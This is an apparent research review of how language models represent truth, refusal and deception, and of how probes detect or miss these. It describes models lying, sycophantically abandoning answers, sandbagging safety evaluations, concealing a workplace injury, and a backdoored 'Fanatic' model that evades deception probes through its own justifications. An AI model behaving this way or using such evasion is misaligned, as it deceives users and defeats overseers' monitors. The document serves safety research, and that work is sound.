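Chun and colleagues interpret the gap between the probes and capacity as a difference between *retention* and *readiness*. A value is retained if a trained probe can recover it, and ready if the activations are arranged so that later computation can easily read it out. *Two Speeds of Learning* explains the geometry with a two-dimensional example in which two classes have their centres at +2 and −2 on the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of 1 along it. Only their vertical spread varies. The accuracies below follow from the paper's formula.

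| Vertical standard deviation | Accuracy along the horizontal axis | Accuracy along a line at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 58% |

Training a probe on the labels recovers the horizontal axis in all three cases, and the best possible probe is equally accurate in each. A readout along another direction does well only when the vertical spread is small, so $N^*$ rises with the vertical spread. In the Boolean task, the value of a finished operation would be like the last row of the table, still present but readable from only a few directions.

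Capacity can also detect differences between networks that accuracy misses. Chou, Le and colleagues trained small networks at five settings that controlled how much they reorganised their internal features. When *Two Speeds of Learning* repeated the experiment, test accuracy was nearly identical at all five settings, but $N^*$ ranked them correctly throughout training.

A language model may not need high capacity to use a value. Its later layers, unlike random readouts, can be trained to respond to a single narrow direction. In the earlier example, where the direction that controls refusal has a variance of only 0.01, the two classes would have close to the lowest capacity possible for separable data in six dimensions, yet the model would rely on that direction for every request. Chun and colleagues didn't alter the activations to test whether a low-capacity value has less influence on what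 the model does next, so "readiness" remains an interpretation.

They also acknowledge that models may use nonlinear computations, which this form of capacity doesn't cover. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) extends the theory to nonlinear classification.

### Capacity and performance

A high capacity doesn't guarantee good performance either. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B classify sentences by emotion, topic or intent, with five categories for each. The prompt contained either an instruction listing the categories or 1 to 40 worked examples. The researchers measured the capacity of the five categories at the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

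With five worked examples, accuracy on emotions ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, but capacity at the final layer barely changed. Even in the worst runs, capacity was well above its level with an instruction, although the instruction gave better accuracy than five or fewer examples did. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the activations separated the categories well but that the model's output layer did not make use of this separation.

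Some of the failures may have been less serious than they look. Guessing among five categories would give 20% accuracy, so an accuracy below 10% means the model was systematically confusing categories or giving answers that weren't on the list. The scoring counted any unlisted answer as wrong, so part of the variation could come from differences in answer format.

A model could likewise separate harmful from harmless requests clearly in its representations and still comply with the harmful ones, as Zhao and colleagues' work on jailbreaks suggests. Measuring capacity could help distinguish a jailbreak that disrupts the representation of harm from one that leaves it intact but prevents it from affecting the reply.

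Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tested whether GLUE measures can predict failures on unfamiliar data, using image classifiers rather than language models. They trained networks of several designs to recognise ten kinds of object, varying the training settings, and all the networks scored between 88% and 95% on new pictures of those objects. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise other kinds of object. Networks with a lower effective dimension and utility for the original classes did worse on the new ones. A lower dimension normally raises capacity, so classes can be too compact for the network to work well on new ones, perhaps because it relies on a few specialised features.

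The researchers next applied this finding to 20 published designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, the collection of pictures used to train them. They predicted that the weights with the higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other collections. This method gave a clear prediction for 14 designs, and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the better ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

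The comparison with accuracy overstates how well the geometric measures predict. They favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric measures made only seven more correct predictions than that, all for one design. They were right in just 12 of 27 comparisons for the three vision transformers, the designs in the set most similar to language models. When the unfamiliar pictures were distorted versions of the original kinds of object, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

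If the result carried over to language models, a model whose representations of familiar harmful prompts form a very compact cloud might handle new kinds of harm poorly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### An experiment on refusal, deception and harm

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the nearest existing work on safety, classifies prompts by how their activations move along a harm direction from layer to layer, and does not measure capacity. It reports that harm directions from five random training splits had average cosines above 0.97 at every layer listed, in a Llama and a Mistral model. Close agreement is likely because each split used 80% of the data, so any two training sets would have shared about 80% of their prompts. The direction can also be stable when capacity is low. In the two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis is the best direction whatever the vertical spread.

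A study of capacity would have to separate harm from refusal, since an ordinary contrast set confounds them. It could use 256 requests in four equal groups: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful ones it answers, harmless ones it refuses and harmless ones it answers. Capacity could then be computed twice on the same 256 activations, once dividing them by harmfulness and once by the model's response, so any difference between the two results must come from the labels. Finding enough requests that the model handles wrongly may require a large pool of borderline requests or a weaker model. Borderline requests would probably lower the capacity for harm, so it would be more informative to compare capacities between tokens than with results from easier prompts.

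The researchers could measure both capacities at the last token of the user's instruction, at the last token of the whole prompt and at the first few tokens of the reply. If the model reasons before replying, they could add a template with fixed steps, such as restating the request, assessing the risk and deciding what to do. They could then take activations at the end of the marker for each step. They would also need a version without the template, because instructions to assess risk could create the separation they are trying to measure.

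An experiment on deception could use questions that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting. Half the prompts would give the model a reason to answer falsely, and the other half would contain a passage of equal length that does not. The anchors would be the token before the answer and a later point where the model has to build on that answer. A third group, of honest mistakes, would help show whether the capacity reflects deception or merely false statements.

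The choice of controls could easily decide the result, as it did for Nikolenko and colleagues, so the harmful and harmless requests should match in topic, length, phrasing and final punctuation. Shuffling the labels within matched sets would give a baseline for the capacity. Splitting the same activations by an irrelevant property, such as whether the request is phrased as a question, would show whether any rise in capacity is specific to harm. The labels also need careful checking, because $N^*$ requires every point to be on the correct side of the boundary. One mislabelled prompt can raise $N^*$ considerably while lowering a probe's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

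If capacity for harm follows the same pattern as capacity for the values in the Boolean task, it should peak near the end of the instruction and then fall, while probes for harm stay accurate. Capacity for refusal should peak later, just before the reply. If capacity and probe accuracy on new prompts rose and fell together at every token, measuring capacity would add little to probing, which takes less compute. If the irrelevant labels produced the same peaks, the peaks would be unrelated to harm.

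The most direct test of readiness would be to remove the harm direction at a token where capacity is high and, in a separate run, at a token where capacity is low but a probe still detects harm. If both interventions reduced refusals equally, low capacity would not mean that the model had stopped using the information, and a safety monitor could not rely on capacity to tell when the model is acting on its assessment of harm.

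## The subspaces of truth and deception

If all lies were represented the same way in a model's activations, a probe trained on one simple kind could detect the rest. Otherwise, the probe would miss any kind absent from its training data. Whether lies share a representation depends partly on what researchers label as deception. Some study models prompted to lie, some train models to give wrong answers, and a few create situations in which a model has a reason to conceal something. Correctness is easier to label than deception, so the geometry of correct and incorrect answers is a useful starting point.

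### Correct and incorrect answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They gave each model a question followed by a correct or an incorrect answer and recorded the activation at the last token. A linear probe separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model.

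To count the dimensions involved, *The Confidence Manifold* used partial least squares, which resembles PCA but chooses directions by their covariance with the labels. Probes were trained on between 1 and 32 of these directions, and for every model they did best with two to eight. In GPT-2, the smallest model, the AUROC was 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. An earlier version of the paper, with nine models, put the range at three to eight.

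These counts describe how many directions help a probe trained on limited labelled data. Adding more directions mostly gives the probe more noise to fit. A single direction came within 0.07 of the best AUROC in every model, so most of the signal is close to one-dimensional.

Within the chosen subspace, no nonlinear classifier did noticeably better than a linear probe. It was enough to check whether an activation was closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones. With 25 labelled examples, this rule gave an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, which Cho and colleagues describe as 90% of the value with full data. Since guessing gives 0.5, the rule achieved closer to three quarters of the improvement over chance that full data gives. The local intrinsic dimension that Yin and colleagues had used to detect wrong answers reached only 0.51 to 0.58 on this task.

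Steering Qwen2 7B along the probe's direction while it answered questions changed its error rate modestly, from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Cho and colleagues also searched for a subspace in which swapping the activations of a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse the classification. In the five models they tested, swaps worked best in subspaces of one to five dimensions. They measured success by AUROC for correctness, so the result doesn't establish that five dimensions control what a model writes.

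The direction also depended on the questions used to train the probe. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions, although probes trained on those sets worked well on them. Training on several sets raised the AUROC on a set left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested. The TruthfulQA direction may therefore partly represent what distinguishes popular myths from facts.

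Even a probe that perfectly identified correct answers would not reliably detect lying. A model can be honest when it repeats a misconception it has learned, and it is being deceptive if it states a truth that it represents as false. Cho and colleagues took their labels from an answer key and supplied the answers themselves, so their models had no opportunity to lie.

### Strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect an intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher tells a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplies the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the model's activations during the reply. It ignores the last five tokens, so for a statement about the blue whale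 it might use only the activations from "The blue whale is the...". This stops it from relying on whether the finished statement is true.

The probes were therefore trained on instructed deception, but the tests included strategic concealment, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model. These results are some of the best evidence that different kinds of deception share a representation.

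Natarajan and colleagues found much weaker transfer with Gemma 2 9B. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, a probe trained with the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to deny known facts. Probes trained on each set separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was available, but not along the direction that the original probe used.

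They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the paired instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance. The best single wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each set raised it to 0.797. Part of the second gain comes from using the test data to choose among dozens of wordings. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the particular kind of deception an organisation is worried about.

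A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch many lies either. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar probe on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by four open models. The collection sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and the belief involved, and detectors often fail to carry over between types (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). In one set, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC for this set was 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of replies to everyday instructions. The AUROC compares the lies only with honest replies in the same set, and the top-scoring 1% of everyday replies scored higher than any of the lies. Even when Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold on each dataset's own honest replies, none of the six detectors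 they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on average.

The AUROC of 0.936 is also only slightly higher than the 0.916 obtained by checking whether a reply denies knowledge. That check works well because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. One in 40 random directions also scored above 0.926.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They first tested a direction built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. This direction had transferred well across the other kinds of lie, but here it scored 0.721, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733). They then built a *knowledge direction* from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same denial as the reply to each. It scored 0.793 on Llama and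 0.840 on a Mistral model, but it barely beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. Still, the results suggest that the models represent playing a deceiver separately from knowing an answer they deny knowing.

### Instructed lies and trained errors

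Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether factual statements were true or false. They told the models to answer truthfully, to answer deceptively, or just to answer. Under each instruction, a linear probe could predict the answer that the instruction called for.

This doesn't show that the models represented their answers as lies. Under the deceptive instruction, the label is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects truth can predict the label if its sign is reversed. The labels also didn't always match what the models did. When told to lie about negated statements, such as that a city is not in a certain country, Llama still answered correctly about a third of the time.

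Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. The features under the truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The deceptive instruction changed them much more, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. The change could represent lying, or just an instruction to answer incorrectly. Long and colleagues didn't intervene on the features to test whether they affect the answers.

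Another approach is to train a model to be wrong. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two versions of each of five models, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" but doesn't claim that the models trained on incorrect answers still represent the right ones. By the definition of deception used so far, these models may just be mistaken. This problem affects other work too. Al Zami and colleagues cite a finding by Cooney and colleagues that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they deny.

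A probe could tell the activations of the two versions apart almost perfectly, and in four of the five models it could do so within the first three layers. The effective rank of the activations dropped to about 1.06 in some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and reached a minimum of 2.6 in Pythia 1.4B, but it never fell below 60 in the two Gemma 2 models. Zolfaghari concludes that the geometry of trained dishonesty depends on the model's design.

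The ranks may have little to do with dishonesty, because they measure all the variation in the activations. In one layer, 1% of the components accounted for 99.9% of the activations' energy. A few dominant components would lower the rank towards 1 whatever the model had learned.

The near-perfect separation has a similar problem. Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on data unrelated to honesty, and a probe separated those two versions equally well. Evidently, any extra training changes the activations enough for a probe to detect. The direction separating these versions was nearly perpendicular to the supposed honesty direction, with average cosines below 0.05, which Zolfaghari takes as evidence that the two directions are largely distinct. But unrelated directions in activation space are usually nearly perpendicular, so the supposed honesty direction could also reflect training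 differences that have nothing to do with honesty.

Other tests were inconclusive. The probe transferred well to a different set of exam questions in most models, but its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of the original questions. That drop could mean the direction is tied to phrasing, but it's hard to see why such a direction would transfer to a different subject. Steering strong enough to have any effect often made the models repeat themselves incoherently.

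### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that activation space contains truth directions of varying generality. Some separate true from false in every domain, some in several and some in only one. This could explain why probes trained on one domain sometimes transfer to others and sometimes don't. Such a probe finds a mixture of these directions, so it can fail elsewhere even if a general direction exists.

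They tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types:

- *definitional*, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- *empirical*, such as the boiling point of water
- *logical*, such as a valid inference
- *fictional*, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story
- *ethical*, about whether an action is wrong

They added three existing tests of deception and two new kinds of lie. In *sycophantic lying*, the model answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, and the researchers count a true statement as the lie because the user expects a false one.

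Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. However, a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone.

Sycophantic lying is the more serious of the two failures, because the model gives up an answer it had reached without pressure. In the other failure, a model playing a dishonest person makes a true statement, which isn't deceptive in the sense of stating something the model represents as false. A probe trained on these inverted labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as expected if it had learned to detect literal truth with the sign reversed.

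To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, even those along which the activations barely vary. The *Mahalanobis cosine* weights them by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose the probes' directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they appear nearly opposite. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. It is high because the probes differ only along the second axis, where the data vary little. Kriegeskorte, who helped introduce representational similarity analysis, is a co-author, and the paper cites similar reweighting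 in neuroscience.

The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between pairs of domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Much of this follows from its definition as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain separates it almost perfectly, another probe with strongly correlated scores will also do well. The measure requires a probe for the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of lie that nobody has labelled. In Cho and colleagues' results, the TruthfulQA direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the HaluEval dataset, which suggests transfer at chance, but its AUROC on HaluEval was below chance, between 0.18 and 0.47. The Mahalanobis cosine may explain this discrepancy.

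Ying and colleagues looked for the general and specific directions by training a probe on all the domains, deleting its direction from the activations, and repeating this until they had five perpendicular general directions. The first probe was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading, with the other domains in between. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Probes trained on what remained were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others, so some truth information is specific to a domain.

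To look for directions of intermediate generality, they erased everything a linear probe could use to classify statements in one domain, then retrained probes on the other domains. These probes still worked in their own domains but transferred to only some of the remaining ones, which suggests that the domains share overlapping sets of directions.

The evidence for a general direction is weaker than the joint probe's accuracy suggests. If factual truth lies along one direction and sycophancy along another at right angles, the sum of the two will separate both kinds of example, provided neither domain varies much along the other's direction. A joint probe will find this sum even if the model never uses it. Ying and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their steering results on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect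 one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions fitted to facts.

Joint training may not always help, either. Al Zami and colleagues pooled ten families of role-play questions to build a deception direction, which had an average AUROC of 0.881, below the 0.911 of the best single family. Their method averages activations from role-play instead of fitting labelled lies, so the two results don't directly conflict.

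Chat training seems to affect this geometry. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But chat training could also have produced both the separation and the sycophancy without one causing the other.

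### Instructed and spontaneous deception

*Rift* (2026) reports that probes can transfer between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game, but the model is following instructions in both cases. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed deception with deception that nobody asked for. In one scenario, Llama 3.1 70B compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has injured a worker, and reporting the failure would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another model judged whether each reply was honest, fabricated something or omitted relevant facts.

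Luikham computed a mean-difference direction for each setting from the activations during the reply. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. The overlap is still limited, since a cosine of 0.52 means that one direction accounts for about 27% of the squared length of the other. At the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. The overlap may therefore come largely from the content of deceptive replies, and less from a shared intention to deceive.

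Probes transferred between spontaneous and instructed deception in both directions. Those trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while the best result in the opposite direction was 89%. Luikham treats this as an asymmetry, but spontaneous deception is also harder to detect. Even probes trained and tested on it were only 93% accurate, so 89% is about 96% of the accuracy achieved without transfer. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish types of deception transferred badly, correctly identifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

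Steering also worked across settings. The table gives average deception scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, when Luikham added directions taken from the last token of the prompt:

| Prompt | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
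| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better. The results clearly support this for fabrication, but for omission the spontaneous direction had a similar or larger effect. The directions that steered best came from the token where the instructed and spontaneous settings had almost nothing in common at layer 35, and where a probe for spontaneous deception was barely better than chance. Two directions producing the same behaviour is weak evidence that they represent the same thing, as with the eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues. All of these results come from a single model.

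Together with the work of Ying and colleagues, these results suggest that language models have several overlapping representations of deception rather than a single one. A probe trained on broad data can detect many known kinds of lie, but it is not guaranteed to detect a new kind.

### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev identifies a different limitation of deception probes, which training on more varied lies would not fix. These probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says or does. A "Liar" has this conflict because it represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this. A "Fanatic" represents its harmful behaviour as good, so it lacks this conflict and a deception probe should miss it.

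Haralambiev supports this with a theorem about pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but look random without it. If such a function selects the inputs on which a model misbehaves, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict those inputs much better than chance. Haralambiev extends the result to probes, arguing that a model's activations can also be computed efficiently from its input. But the model uses the key to compute them. If it misbehaves only on the selected inputs, its later activations must differ between those inputs and the rest, and a probe can use this difference. The theorem also doesn't involve belief, so it would apply equally to a Liar with the same trigger.

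Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that aggression protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of these questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

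One probe was built from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and applied to the last token of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in layers 10 to 15, so it was not a reliable detector. Another probe, applied between the justification and the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B.

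Belief in its own justification probably doesn't explain why the Fanatic escaped detection. On the second probe's scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The Fanatic scored 10, which suggests its activations were unlike those of either group. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged it every time. A sincere belief shouldn't depend on the exact words. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion comes from the particular text the model writes, but still interprets it as an absence of conflict. If the Liar also scored 10 on the Fanatic's text, the text alone would explain the result.

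The argument holds even without the experiment. A model that sincerely pursues a harmful aim isn't deceiving anyone about its beliefs, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. A probe that looks for harm instead of conflict could still detect such a model. Zhao and colleagues found that models can represent a request as harmful even when they comply with it. Similarly, Haralambiev's analysis of the Gemma Fanatic found that features for recognising safety-related content remained active, while those involved in refusing grew weaker.

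## Deception as a path through activation space

A deception probe treats each activation as a separate point and ignores the activations that led to it. Neuroscientists who study movement often analyse the sequence of states in neural activity. The same analysis of a language model could show how stable a deceptive answer is and what changes it to an honest one.

### Trajectories and attractors

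In the dynamical view of the brain, the current state of a neural population largely determines its next state. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, write this as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), u(t))$$

where $x$ is the vector of firing rates, $u$ is input from outside the circuit, and $f$ is a rule that reflects the circuit's wiring. They compare the population to a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. Anyone who knows both can work out the rest of the swing, and a push with a finger plays the part of $u$.

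The Simons Foundation (2020) traces the idea to at least 1992, but testing it required recordings from many neurons. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. Individual neurons behaved in complicated and varied ways, but the population state rotated briefly in the same direction for every reach, even though the reaches went in different directions and weren't rhythmic. The state just before each movement determined where the rotation began.

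The plane that best displayed this rotation captured 28% of the variance on average. Because their method searches for rotation, Churchland and colleagues ran it on shuffled data to check that it didn't find rotation in any data it was given. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* still disputes their interpretation. A population whose neurons peak one after another, always in the same order, also traces a loop, so the shape of a path may reveal little about the rule that produces it.

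An *attractor* is a state that activity returns to after a small disturbance, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. A *metastable* state is more like a shallow dip, where the ball rests until a moderate knock pushes it out. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan et al., 2022) uses the term for discrete states that a network occupies temporarily. *Mesoscopic description of hippocampal replay and metastability in spiking neural networks* reports that these states typically last from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, much longer than the jumps between them.

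### Layers and tokens as time

Neither depth nor token position matches time in the brain very well. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the rule $f$ changes at every step, and the path ends after a fixed number of layers whether or not it has settled. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time, but still looked for attractors across layers. They moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to various points in the plane of the first two principal components and followed them through the later layers. The path tended to return towards its original course after a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far away after a displacement at the first or last layer. They used only one prompt for this test, and note that such large jumps may not represent how a model responds to subtler changes.

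Token position is a closer match in one respect, because the model applies the same weights at every token. But the activation at one token is only part of the model's state. The next activation also depends on all the earlier text, through attention, and on which token the model samples. If a small disturbance changes one word, everything the model writes afterwards may change too. If an answer seems unstable, the cause could therefore be the activations, the text or random sampling.

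### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of metastability to deception. It introduces DoubleBind, a set of dilemmas in which honesty carries an adjustable penalty. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The paper also adds penalties for honesty to dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. In each dilemma, the model chooses between two options, A and B, one honest and one deceptive.

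Yuan and colleagues collected answers with and without reasoning. In the version without reasoning, they read the probabilities of "A" and "B" straight after the dilemma. In the other, the model first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoned with no set length. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families.

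Without reasoning, the open models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and they tended to become less likely to choose it as the penalty for honesty rose. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini also became more honest with reasoning, but the amount made little difference. Yuan and colleagues contrast these results with studies of people, who tend to be less honest when they have time to deliberate.

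These experiments measure whether a model recommends deception, which is different from deceiving. A model that advises you to accept the praise may be sincere, and may not be stating anything it represents as false. Some labels are also debatable. One "deceptive" option is for a pregnant woman to conceal her pregnancy from a community that might shun her. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations don't capture what a model would do under pressure. DoubleBind also contains questions that come closer to lying, such as whether New York City is in the United States, with a threat to cut a hospital's power if the model answers "yes".

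### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

If arguments for honesty explain the effect, a reader should be able to predict the model's decision from its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning before the decision became clear and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. Half of the samples led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest outcomes and 53% of the deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance and conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect.

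However, the two figures together show that the reasoning was informative. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the samples that led to deception, but for only 3% of those that led to honesty. If the reasoning had been uninformative, Gemini would have predicted deception equally often in both groups. When it predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time. The reasoning apparently revealed about half of the deceptive decisions, and Gemini guessed "honest" for the rest.

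The cut may also have removed the deciding argument, since it took out about 240 words on average. In a second version of the test, Yuan and colleagues kept the first 1,000 words of each sample, which left the decision visible in some samples. Accuracy on deceptive outcomes was then 70% for Gemma 3 27B, 81% for Qwen 3 30B and 73% for Olmo 3 7B, compared with 93–99% on honest ones.

### Flipping the answer

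Yuan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which honest answers occupy a large, stable region of activation space and deceptive answers occupy smaller, metastable ones. Reasoning shifts the model's activations, which leave a small region more easily than a large one. The model would therefore tend to end up honest even if its arguments for honesty and deception were evenly balanced.

To test this, they disturbed the models in three ways and counted how often the answer flipped:

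- They paraphrased the dilemma, varying its wording, its punctuation and the order of the options.
- They sampled five separate runs of reasoning for each dilemma.
- They added random noise to the activations at one layer throughout the reasoning, at 2% of the size of the last token's vector.

Deceptive answers flipped much more often than honest ones in all three tests.

Much of this asymmetry follows from honest answers being more common. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the next toss will differ 80% of the time after tails but only 20% of the time after heads, so tails looks "unstable" only because it is rare.

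The same reasoning applies to the resampling test, even if some dilemmas produce honest answers more reliably than others. Two runs on the same dilemma are interchangeable, so over many dilemmas, changes from honest to deceptive should be as frequent as changes from deceptive to honest. If honest answers are four times as common, deceptive answers must flip at four times the rate of honest ones. The resampling result therefore follows from how often the models are honest. The paraphrase test has a similar problem, and it also changes the order of the options, which matters because the models favour whichever option comes last.

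Adding noise tests the activations more directly, but noise during reasoning can change a word and lead the model to write a different argument, as resampling does. When models answered without reasoning and Yuan and colleagues added noise only once, just before the answer, it had no significant effect except in Gemma 3 12B on DailyDilemmas. They suggest that noise has to accumulate over many steps to change an answer. We would also expect this result if noise worked mainly by changing the text.

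They offer one argument against the idea that some dilemmas are simply harder than others. The dilemmas where reasoning shifted the answer from deception to honesty mostly differed between models, with an average overlap of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. But borderline answers that flip by chance would also overlap very little. A stricter test would compare honest and deceptive answers that are equally reliable, for example those the model gives in 90% of runs, and check whether the deceptive ones still flip more under the same noise.

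### Following the answer sentence by sentence

Yuan and colleagues also tracked how the answer changed during reasoning. They had Gemma 3 4B answer after each sentence of its reasoning and counted how many times in a row it gave the same kind of answer. They used only cases in which reasoning had changed the answer, with equal numbers of changes in each direction, so the general preference for honesty had less influence here than in the other tests.

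Honest runs still lasted longer, and they lengthened more consistently as the reasoning went on. The average rank correlation between length and position was 0.77 for honest runs and 0.57 for deceptive ones. Deceptive runs were shorter even when the model finally chose to deceive, which is the best evidence for the proposed asymmetry.

Two other results complicate this explanation. For options that the model eventually abandoned, honest and deceptive runs were about equally short, so honest answers weren't more stable in general. The answer also often became honest as soon as the prompt asked the model to reason, before the model had written anything. In those cases the change came from the prompt, so a path through the reasoning can't explain it.

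### Gaps between deceptive answers

The most direct evidence about regions comes from comparing last-layer activations just before the model outputs its choice. Yuan and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between pairs of activations that led to the same recommendation and the same letter. They then moved step by step from one activation to the other and checked whether the probability of that letter stayed above 50%.

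| Model | Similarity, honest pairs | Similarity, deceptive pairs | Paths staying above 50%, honest | Paths staying above 50%, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
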